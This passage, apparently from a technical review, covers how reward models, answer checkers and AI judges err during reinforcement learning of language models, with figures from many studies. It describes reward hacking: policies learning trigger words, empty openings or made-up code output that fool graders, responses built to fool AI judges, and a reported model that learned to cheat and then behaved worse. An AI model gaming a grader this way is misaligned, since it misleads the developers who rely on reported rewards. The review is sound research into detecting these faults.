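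The search covers one topic at a time, such as requests for a how-to guide. Several language models write responses to requests on the topic, and the reward model scores them. Another language model then receives responses to the same request, sorted by score, and proposes features that might explain the order. The researchers reverse the scores and ask for features of the responses that appear to score low, which actually scored high. This encourages the language model to look for faults in the responses the reward model favors. The researchers also don't mention reward model biases, because the language model might then list those it knows from its training data.

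To test a proposed feature, a language model rewrites responses so that they have the feature and otherwise change as little as possible. The researchers then calculate two numbers:

- the bias strength, which is the average score with the feature minus the average score without it;
- the judge's win rate, which is the share of pairs in which an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature (a tie counts as half).

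A feature counts as a bias if its strength is above zero and its win rate is below 50%. The search keeps the features that best combine a high strength with a low win rate, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and repeats. The researchers test the remaining features again on new requests, using three different models to do the rewriting. They also read through the results to remove duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind.

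This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them passed a final test on requests the search had never used. Three others raised the reward model's scores, but the judge didn't clearly dislike them. For example, adding "Hope this helps!" to programming answers raised the score by about 0.9, and the judge was indifferent.

### Extra spaces and invented details

One confirmed bias favoured triple spacing between words. The search found it after a typo in a sampled response led the language model to propose spelling errors as a feature. Spelling errors and repeated words lowered scores, but a later variation with extra spaces raised them. In the final test, on requests for opinions about politics, triple spacing added 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which model rewrote the responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.2 points predicts that people would prefer the triple-spaced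 version 77% of the time, but the AI judge preferred it in 2% of pairs.

The effect varied greatly between topics:

| Topic | Change in score from triple spacing |
|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| The model's own consciousness | +2.31 |
| Opinions on politics | +1.39 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| High school mathematics | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

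Triple spacing raised the average score in 13 of the 20 topics and lowered it in 7, but the average change across all 20 was only +0.07. An auditor who had pooled the topics would have concluded that spacing did not affect the reward model's scores. Lists gave a similar result, with an effect of 0.02 on a broad mixture of requests and 2.30 on how-to guides.

Another confirmed bias was towards invented evidence. When users asked about plausible events that had never happened, the reward model gave higher scores on average to responses edited to include an unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. In one pair, the original response declined to provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the edited version added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief.

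The researchers suspected a more general preference for specific but false details about the event, and wrote their own description of it. Adding such details raised scores by 2.52 points, twice as much as the quotations did, while the judge preferred responses containing them in only about 16% of pairs. An automated search may therefore report just one example of a broader fault, and someone still has to read the pairs to recognize that fault.

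At least one of the ten confirmed biases is open to question. Replies to people who believe in conspiracy theories scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher when they included a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. In some of the published examples, the original reply was little more than "I can't help with that", so the reward model may have been favoring any reply that offered more than a refusal. Whether the suggestion makes such a reply worse is also a matter of opinion, and that judgment came mainly from an AI judge.

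The choice of rewriting model can matter even more. Long bullet points seemed to raise scores for TikTok video ideas by 6.37 with one rewriter, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. An audit that used only the first rewriter might have reported this as the largest bias. The effect failed the final test, which required a clear result with at least two of the three rewriters.

### What an automated search can miss

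To test whether the first step of the search overlooks biases, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted three: a preference for an opening such as "Sure", for section headings, and for lists. They added a fixed bonus to an ordinary reward model's score whenever a response had the chosen feature, and subtracted the same amount from the score of a copy that served as the judge. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

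The language model often proposed the right feature, even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. It did best when the sampled responses included a fair share with the feature and a fair share without it. But each condition had only ten runs, and eight successes in ten, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate from 49% to 94%.

Success with such a weak signal also suggests that the language model wasn't using only the scores. It may have detected the headings and inferred that they mattered. That would help it find familiar biases like these three, but not unusual ones. None of the responses sampled for the politics topic had triple spacing, so the search could reach it only through repeated variation. With the same total number of candidates, five rounds of variation gave better results than one, although the researchers ran each version only once.

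A reward that favours triple spacing, like one that gives a high score to an odd one-word answer, hardly matters if the policy never writes that way. Favouring mentions of goblins mattered more because OpenAI found them in responses the policy wrote during training. An auditor could combine the two methods by taking suspicious words from such responses and testing them with rewritten pairs.

Both methods look for features of a response that earn too many points, but sorting responses by score may not reveal other kinds of faults. For example, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's finding, also in 2026, that it had shown some graders text they should not have seen.

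Other reward models have biases too, not just Skywork-V2-8B. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five highly rated reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to fix them. They also found that the reward models favored the styles of particular language models and that answer order affected the scores.

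Once an auditor has identified a bias, the same kind of rewriting can help remove it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that started from 50 pairs of responses scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and produced six suspected biases, including padding and prestigious-sounding language. To correct a bias towards a feature, the researchers took pairs of a better and a worse response and added the feature to the worse one without improving its content. They then trained the reward model to keep preferring the better response, which made it less sensitive to the feature.

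## Answer checkers and AI judges: right answers rejected, empty answers accepted

Answer checkers and many AI judges only pass or fail a response. Finding the false fails among the rejected responses takes different methods from finding the false passes among the accepted ones.

### Reading the rejected answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited the answers rejected by Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based answer checker. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer over 250,000 mathematics problems with stored answers, four times each. Of the responses with a final answer in the expected box, the checker marked 226,000 wrong. Two language models from different developers regraded these, and a response counted as a false fail only if both models judged it right, as they did for 87,000 (38.5%).

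Because the regraders are AI judges too, Xu and colleagues read 200 of the supposed false fails themselves and found one mistake, which makes an error rate above 3% unlikely. They didn't check the responses that either model had rejected, and some of those were probably right as well, so 38.5% is more likely to be too low than too high.

The paper's abstract presents this figure as a share of all responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones. The false-fail rate, which is the share of right responses that the checker rejected, is much lower. There were a million responses, four for each of 250,000 problems. If the checker accepted the 774,000 responses outside the rejected pile, and all of those were right, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 right responses, or about 10%. The true rate is somewhat higher if some of the 774,000 were wrong or had no boxed answer.

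The share of rejected responses that are right also depends on how good the model is. With the earlier symbols (p for the true success rate, f for the false-fail rate and g for the false-pass rate), it is

pf / (pf + (1 − p)(1 − g)).

When a checker rejects 10% of right answers (f = 10%) and accepts no wrong ones (g = 0), 9% of its rejections are right answers if the model succeeds half the time. That share rises to 38% if the model succeeds 86% of the time and 66% if it succeeds 95% of the time, because a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers to reject. Reading rejections is therefore most productive when a model is already doing well on the test.

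False fails also make some tasks look impossible. Xu and colleagues trained another model on harder problems, having it answer each one eight times. Early in training, the checker found no right answer to about 50% of the problems, but when language models regraded the answers, this fell to 35%. The model had therefore solved about three in ten of the problems it seemed never to solve. These problems came from a set chosen for low pass rates, which probably made the effect larger, because a problem also gets a low pass rate when the checker can't recognize its right answers.

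### What the checker failed to match

Xu and colleagues divided the false fails into seven classes. The most common cause was a difference in language, followed by formatting and then notation. They give examples of each:

| Class | Stored answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | (1 − p²)/3 | (−p² + 1)/3 |
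| Numbers | 10³ | 1000 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

Some of their other examples are debatable, such as an answer of 1.3% where the stored answer is 1.27%, or 85.71 where it is 600/7. Whether these are right depends on whether the question allows rounding or asks for an exact value. A rule loose enough to accept them on every question would also accept some wrong answers, as did the checker in Xin's audit that tolerated any error below one part in ten thousand.

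A checker's settings can matter as much as its rules. In the audit that used rewritten stored answers, the four set-ups accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8% of the rewrites. The two lowest rates came from the same software library, Math-Verify, set to look for answers in LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics) in one case and for plain expressions in the other. These two set-ups disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

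Xin found that spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of these failures under the LaTeX setting and 74.1% under the plain one. Hard mathematics caused few of them. Adding a period to the end of an accepted answer could make the checker reject it. The set-up that accepted 87.3% of the rewrites never rejected one, but it crashed or ran out of time on the other 12.7%. If a training program counts a missing verdict as a fail, these cases look just like wrong rejections, but loosening the comparison rule wouldn't fix them.

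The range from 53.8% to 95.2% overstates how much the set-ups would differ on a real test. Xin scored each set-up only on the forms it claims to handle, so the four didn't face exactly the same rewrites, and models don't write these forms in the proportions Xin tested. Of the 4,990 stored answers, 2,000 were synthetic. Without them, the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%, and the two most tolerant set-ups swap places. Even so, two laboratories could report different scores for the same model because of a setting that, according to Xin, almost nobody states.

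### Submissions that ought to fail

False passes are harder to find in the records of a training run, because an accepted wrong response earns the same reward as an accepted right one. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that, in general, developers cannot detect wrongly accepted responses from what they observe during this kind of training alone. Their method adds audits that check whether some responses are correct.

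An auditor can also submit work known to be bad, such as an empty file, text unrelated to the task, or a good answer with one deliberate fault. If the grader accepts it, the auditor can identify a false pass without working out the right answer. This is the counterpart of Xin's test with rewritten answers.

AI judges can accept responses with no content that could answer the question. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this, and Gupta and Joshi report its results for four judges, whose average false-pass rates ranged from 6% to about 81%. Larger judges weren't reliably harder to fool. The researchers chose responses that they expected to fool a judge, so these rates don't apply to ordinary wrong answers, though a policy in training may learn to write such responses if they earn rewards. Training a judge on incomplete responses labeled as wrong reduced its false-pass rate to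 0.1%, but the researchers tested the new judge only on stored responses and didn't train a policy against it.

AI judges also give credit for missing work when nobody is trying to fool them. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 42 models on up to 233 agent tasks. In pilot runs, their AI judge gave points to empty outputs, attempts in which the agent had done nothing substantial, and attempts missing a required file. They then wrote rules to flag suspicious scores and sent the flagged cases to a second judge from a different model family. This removed 143 positive scores out of 9,218 attempts, about 1.6%.

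That percentage doesn't estimate the judge's false-pass rate, because the 9,218 attempts include some that a program graded without the judge, and the second judge saw only cases that the rules had flagged. The first judge received a summary of what the agent had done, while the second received the full record, so some of the unsupported scores may have come from the summary rather than from poor judgment.

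### One wrong number

Graders for office work must assess whole documents, so partial faults matter. Scale, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, reviewed such graders for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software to produce spreadsheets, reports and slides. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes 603 checking programs that Scale generated with coding models. All of them gave full marks to the reference answers, which is the usual test of whether a checker works.

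The researchers then changed the most important number in each of the documents for 38 tasks. No checker failed the altered document, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number, but it was one of many items in a weighted average, so the total score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%.

Testing a checker on reference answers can only reveal false fails, so a checker that gives full marks to every file would also pass. If the 38 tasks are typical, the result means that fewer than about 8% of such checkers would fail a document whose main number is wrong. Shi and colleagues recommend requiring the most important facts to be correct for a pass, so that correct formatting can't make up for a wrong total. They also found graders that could give over 80% to a blank template or an unedited copy of the original file.

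One of Scale's AI judges made errors in both directions because its input was missing charts. The software that prepared a financial memo for the judge extracted the text and tables but left out the charts, so the judge gave the reference answer only half marks. It still marked the chart items as correct, while stating that it could not verify the data. After the researchers added a step that processed the images, the reference answer scored 0.98, and the judge also caught a chart from another model that showed a loss as a gain.

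Shi and colleagues report that the checkers and the judge agreed on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. This is limited evidence that the grading is accurate, because it leaves out the items the judge failed, and both graders could pass the same bad work. The review is also Scale's own account of graders it built for its own training data.

### Seven planted faults

Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, ran a similar test on AI judges. Seven language models graded data science projects against a 26-item rubric. The assignment, meant for statistics students, was to find a data set, analyze it and write a short paper. Alexander took one project that ran without errors and had scored well, made seven copies, and planted one fault in each. Every model graded every version three times.

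| Version of the project | Average of all seven graders | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95 | 82 | 92 | 100 |
| Invented data described as downloaded | 14 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Adjustment missing from the model but claimed in the paper | 90 | 77 | 77 | 100 |
| Wrong main result | 92 | 82 | 87 | 100 |
| Tests that check nothing | 92 | 80 | 88 | 100 |
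| Wrong data source named | 93 | 83 | 90 | 100 |
| Causal claim from a model that can't support one | 93 | 85 | 86 | 100 |
| Broken reference to a table | 95 | 84 | 93 | 100 |

Only the invented data changed the average mark much, and even that is little evidence of how the judges weigh faults, because the grading instructions told them to give zero to any project that used generated data in the main paper. Six of the seven judges did so every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 100 every time, which is why the average was 14 instead of zero.

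A judge may deduct little for one of the other faults because it missed the fault, or because it detected the fault but took points off only the few rubric items affected. In the second case the problem is the rubric, just as the problem with the 13 checkers in Scale's review that detected the wrong number was a weighted average. Reading the judges' comments as well as their marks would show which explanation is right.

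In either case, someone who saw only the mark would learn almost nothing about these faults. Repeated marks from one judge for the same project differed by almost 4 points on average, which is more than the deduction for most of the faults. Opus 5.5 gave three of the faulty versions a slightly higher mark than the original. These results come from one project, and a different one might have led to larger deductions.

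### A checker and a judge on the same test

The studies so far graded different material, which makes it hard to compare rule-based checkers with AI judges. Cai and colleagues tried both on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The AI judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The formula for the observed pass rate shows what these error rates would do to models of different ability:

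| True success rate | Pass rate from the checker | Pass rate from the judge | Wrong answers among those the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.9% | 43.6% | 62% |
| 60% | 53.8% | 63.7% | 21% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 78.8% | 4% |

For the model that succeeds 60% of the time, the judge's pass rate is closer to the truth than the checker's, because the wrong answers it accepts are partly offset by the right answers it rejects. But the judge gets 23% of individual verdicts wrong, compared with 6% for the checker. The judge also shrinks the 70-point difference between the weakest and strongest models to 35 points, while the checker shrinks it only to 63.

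### What decides the direction of error

Rules more often err by rejecting too many answers and AI judges by accepting too many, as happened on MATH-500. But Gupta and Joshi found enough exceptions among the studies they surveyed to argue that the direction of the error depends on what a grader checks and who built it.

Rule-based checkers that compare answers rejected an average of 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics, but 42% to 65% on general science questions, where answers are more often in words. They almost never accepted a wrong answer in mathematics, but rule-based checkers can also be too lenient. In one study, models had to find a logical rule that explained some examples. The checker tested only whether the examples ended up with the right labels, so models could pass by listing the labels without finding any rule. Among model-based graders, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM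 accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Test suites written by language models also tend to reject working programs.

Many of these cases seem to result from how the grader handles something it can't assess. A checker that looks for a match fails any answer it can't match, so its errors are mostly correct answers marked wrong. A program that checks a list of properties ignores everything else, so a fault outside the list doesn't lower the score. The judge that couldn't see the charts gave credit for them, but its developers could have instructed it to withhold credit for anything it couldn't verify. An auditor can find out how a grader handles such cases in a few minutes by submitting an unusual but correct answer and a blank one.

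Someone who filters training data will usually prefer false fails, which discard good examples, to false passes, which add bad ones. The loss is more serious if the discarded examples are all of one kind.

### False fails on hard problems

A judge's errors can also depend heavily on the difficulty of the problem. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou et al., 2026), cited by Gupta and Joshi, studied an AI judge that had to assess each solution without a stored answer. The judge rejected 0.6% of the right responses to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter.

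A finding that Alexander cites from the same study helps to explain this. Judges that are better at solving problems tend to be better at checking solutions to them. A judge that would have answered a problem wrongly may see a right answer as mistaken.

Suppose a model solves 95% of the problems in the easiest quarter and 20% of those in the hardest. Across both quarters, the judge rejects 9% of the right responses, an error rate many developers would accept. But a training set filtered by this judge would lose about half of the few right solutions to the hardest problems.

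As the model writing the solutions got stronger, the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected fell from 68% to 17%. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. A judge's error rates on one model's responses therefore may not hold for a better model, or for the same model later in training.

Both of these results concern a judge without a stored answer. A checker with a stored answer doesn't need to solve the problem, so difficulty can't cause errors in the same way. It can still make more errors on hard problems if their answers are more often long expressions or sentences that its rules can't match.

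### Nine judges, about two votes

Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces errors well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

A standard formula relates the number of judges n and the average correlation ρ between their errors to the equivalent number of independent judges:

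n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With nine judges, the result is 2 when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, adding more judges barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

Suppose nine judges are each wrong about 20% of the responses. If they erred independently, their majority would be wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose that on 44% of the responses something leads them all to the same verdict, right or wrong, and that they err independently on the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.44, and the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. The panel is still better than a single judge, but it makes about five times as many errors as it would if the judges erred independently.

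Correlated errors also make it less useful to read the cases on which two judges disagree. If the errors were independent, the second judge would repeat 20% of the first one's errors. It repeats 55% when the correlation is 0.44, so an auditor who reads only the disagreements misses more than half of the first judge's errors. Giving some judges' votes more weight doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Kohli's study, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one whose judges err independently.

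Alexander's results also suggest that judges can agree with each other without being right. Any two judges' marks for the same projects had a correlation of at least 0.78, excluding Haiku 4.5, whose marks were erratic. When the same six judges graded 56 projects by real students, their marks had correlations of only 0.61 to 0.74 with the teaching assistants' marks. The two sets of projects aren't directly comparable, because some of the projects by language models didn't run at all, which makes it easier for judges to agree on an order. But all the judges were also harsher than the teaching assistants on the students' projects, by an average of 10 to 48 points out of 100, so averaging the judges' marks would not have removed the difference.

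A judge may also share weaknesses with the model whose work it grades. Haiku 4.5, which gave full marks to the project with invented data, often invented data when it wrote projects itself. When all seven models graded Haiku 4.5's first attempts, Opus 5.5 gave an average score of 2%, while Haiku 4.5 gave 54%. A developer who used Haiku 4.5 both to write projects and to grade them would have missed its most serious fault much of the time.

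Grading more responses to the same problem has the same limitation as adding judges. In another study cited by Gupta and Joshi, Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem. By the formula above, those eight responses count as fewer than two independent ones when estimating the checker's failure rate, though some of the correlation may reflect the problem's difficulty.

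### Combining a checker with a judge

Graders that work in different ways may share fewer errors, but the rule for combining them still matters. Take the checker and the judge from the MATH-500 comparison and suppose that their errors are independent:

| A response passes if | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| the checker accepts it | 10.4% | 0% |
| the judge accepts it | 16.2% | 33.6% |
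| either accepts it | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| both accept it | 24.9% | 0% |

Passing a response when either the checker or the judge accepts it rescues most of the right answers that the checker rejects, but it also passes every wrong answer that the judge accepts. Requiring both to accept it protects against false passes no better than the checker alone, and it rejects more right answers.

Xu and colleagues chose the lenient combination. They trained a small judge on examples of right and wrong answers and used it only on responses that Prime Verifier had rejected, which added about 6% to the compute used in training. Since this judge can only turn rejections into passes, its false-pass rate determines whether the combination is an improvement. Gupta and Joshi note that the paper doesn't report that rate. A judge trained for this narrow task may well do better than the 33.6% in the table, and an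 auditor could check by reading a sample of the rejections it overturned. Two language models had already accepted the 200 false fails that Xu and colleagues read by hand, and this reading was the only check in the audit that didn't depend on another model's verdict.

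## Training on rewards that are wrong on purpose

A developer may know that a grader rejects 10% of right answers without knowing how much those errors will degrade a model trained on its rewards. To measure this, researchers take a grader that is nearly always right and corrupt its rewards in a controlled way. They train one model on the corrupted rewards and another on the original ones, then compare the two.

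### One step of GRPO

Most of these experiments use GRPO or a close variant. GRPO gives each response in a group an advantage based on how its reward compares with the group's average. It then updates the policy to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Many versions also use clipping, which limits how much one update can change a response's probability.

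Suppose that A and B are the only right responses in a group of eight, and that the grader accepts both of them but also accepts C, which is wrong. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484. All three accepted responses therefore get an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and the other five get −0.77. The table compares this with a correct grader and with one that wrongly rejects B:

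| Response | No errors | False pass for C | False fail for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | +1.73 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| B (right) | +1.73 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| C (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| D to H (wrong) | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

The false pass makes training raise the probability of C as much as that of A and B, the two correct responses, and it weakens the push towards A and B. The false fail discourages B only mildly and strengthens the push towards A.

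If a faulty grader rejects all eight responses in a group, or accepts all eight, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. A false fail therefore does the most harm on hard tasks, where it may remove the only success in the group.

### Random errors and the factor J

When errors are random, their average effect depends mainly on one number. Let f again be the false-fail rate and g the false-pass rate. A right response earns an average reward of 1 − f, because the grader rejects a share f of them, and a wrong response earns g. The difference is

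J = (1 − f) − g = 1 − f − g.

With a false-pass rate of 15% and a false-fail rate of 10%, right responses receive an average reward of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.15, so J is 0.75. Statisticians call J Youden's index, and Fiedler measured it for AI judges.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the average reward as g + J × (true reward). GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant g and leaves the true reward scaled by J.

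Dividing by the standard deviation changes the result slightly. If q is the observed pass rate, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)), and the average advantage of right responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. For a task that the policy solves 25% of the time, the error rates above raise the observed pass rate to about 34% and reduce this gap from 2.31 to 1.59. The signal is then 69% as strong as it would be without errors, which is slightly less than J.

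Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to predict how training proceeds. In the simplest version of their model, the policy's true success rate p on a task changes at a speed proportional to

(J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]².

When J is positive, however small, p rises toward 100%, and errors only slow the rise. With J at 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would without errors. When J is zero, right and wrong responses get the same reward on average, so p doesn't systematically improve. When J is negative, wrong responses get more reward than right ones, and p falls toward zero. The formula also predicts slow learning on tasks that the policy almost always or almost never solves, and no learning on tasks it can't solve.

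To test this, they trained Qwen2.5 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems and reversed the test suites' verdicts at chosen rates. They repeated each setting five times.

| J | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
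| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model's accuracy was about 12.8% before training, so it moved in the predicted direction in every row. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, so the experiment doesn't show that the slower runs would eventually have caught up.

With J at 0.3, false passes did more harm than false fails. The standard deviation may explain why. At the starting success rate, the grader with 70% false fails accepts only about 4% of responses, so σ is 0.19 and the gap J/σ is 1.56. The grader with 70% false passes accepts 74%, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, because almost three-quarters of the groups scored by the grader with false fails contain no accepted response. Rad and colleagues instead point to their formula for the final stage of training, but it predicts faster learning without false fails, the opposite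 of what they found.

The prediction that errors only slow training also assumes no penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. With such a penalty, the success rate settles at an intermediate level that depends on J, so random errors also lower the final accuracy.

### Planting errors that a policy can learn

The prediction from J also assumes that the error rates don't depend on what the policy writes. Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a policy can learn to cause errors or avoid them. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly. This let them track the policy's true accuracy while training it on corrupted rewards.

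The two main models were Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 3 7B, neither of which had been tuned to follow instructions. At each of 500 steps, a policy answered 64 new sums four times each. The planted errors were of several types. Some reversed verdicts at random, some rejected right answers with a certain format, and some accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one or contained a certain word. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 separate sums:

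| Planted error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
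| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although when the grader rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo was still well behind at the end of training. Systematic false fails did less harm than one might expect, because the policies learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both then learned arithmetic. But a policy can't avoid false fails that cover a whole subject, so it would learn nothing from tasks in that subject.

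Systematic false passes had lasting effects. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every response passed by about step 50. Most groups of responses then had identical rewards, so the policy stopped improving. Accepting responses that contained the word "python" did far more damage, leaving both models much worse at arithmetic than before training.

Repeating the main experiments with other random seeds, two other algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model gave broadly the same pattern.

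### Why one word was worse than another

Policies rewarded for using the word "Certainly" mostly opened with it and then worked through the sum as before. Those rewarded for "python" wrote computer code and made up its output, so the reward also reinforced a habit that led to wrong answers. Similarly, the reward for playfulness in ChatGPT also increased its use of creature words.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They calculate each response's advantage using the correct grader, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger, the word or phrase that causes the false pass. In the group of eight, right responses have a true advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones have −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage is +0.96 if it appears in A, B and C, and −0.58 if it appears only in C, D and E.

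To test the idea, they collected 10,240 responses from the untrained model and picked out three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 policies, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase that triggers a false pass | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
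| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common before training, so the two graders began with similar error rates. J started close to 0.9 for both, and random errors at that level would predict nearly normal learning. One policy kept most of its accuracy, while the other learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was less than half as common, and the policy in that case stopped using the phrase and learned normally.

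A grader with a lower error rate can still train a worse policy. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it initially passed fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on both sides. But the policies ended up less accurate, probably because the rewards pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" caused a false pass only half the time, the policies didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with a correct grader. A policy could earn nearly all the available reward by learning arithmetic, but only about half by relying on the word alone. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but accuracy didn't fully collapse.

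Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models didn't harm it. Examining the grader alone therefore can't show an auditor how much harm an error will do. An auditor who suspects a trigger can sample the model's responses before training, count how often the trigger appears, and check whether the responses containing it are more or less accurate than the rest.

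Real graders have caused similar collapses. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers trained a policy against an AI judge that accepted empty openings, 94.26% of the policy's responses became "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance seems to have determined whether the policy found the error. The harm may go beyond lost accuracy. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a model trained in flawed environments learned to cheat and then behaved much worse in other simulated situations.

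Other systematic errors don't spread during training. In Zhang's experiment with weak tests for Python exercises, the share of false passes didn't grow during training in any of the three model families, and in one it shrank. Gupta and Joshi add that the weak tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on separate exercises. Each exercise's tests had their own gaps, so no single phrase or habit would have earned false passes on all the exercises.

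### Why some studies find wrong rewards almost harmless

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the reward of every response to a random 40% of the questions, so right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. The model still improved from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct.

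Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion after replacing stored answers with wrong answers that a model had produced. El Mansouri and colleagues, in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), also found large losses, in their case from random reversals. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), found both tolerance and damage, depending on how they reversed the rewards. Gupta and Joshi give the figures for all rows but the first:

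| Study | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 72.02% instead of 75.85% |
| Plesner and colleagues | All rewards reversed in up to 15% of groups | Within 2 points of correct rewards |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of individual rewards reversed | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% of stored answers wrong | 1.5 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | All stored answers wrong | 9.8 points lower |
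| Xu and colleagues | Right answers rejected by a real checker | 51.82 instead of 54.46 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Individual rewards reversed at random | 0.2 to 30.7 points lower |

Part of the disagreement comes from the type of error. Random reversals don't favor any particular mistake, so over many questions the correct rewards outweigh them as long as J is positive. A wrong stored answer rewards the same mistake each time the question comes up. If a model produced the wrong answer, the policy is also fairly likely to write it and be rewarded.

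The way GRPO compares responses may explain why Plesner and colleagues' two results differ. Suppose all eight responses to a hard question are wrong. If every reward is reversed, all eight pass, and the policy still learns nothing from the group. If each reward instead has a 10% chance of being reversed, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong response passes and gets reinforced over others that are no worse. These updates add noise to training without pushing the policy in any consistent direction. Lv and colleagues argue that reversing individual rewards hardly matters, but their argument may not apply to GRPO because they used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second model instead of the group's average.

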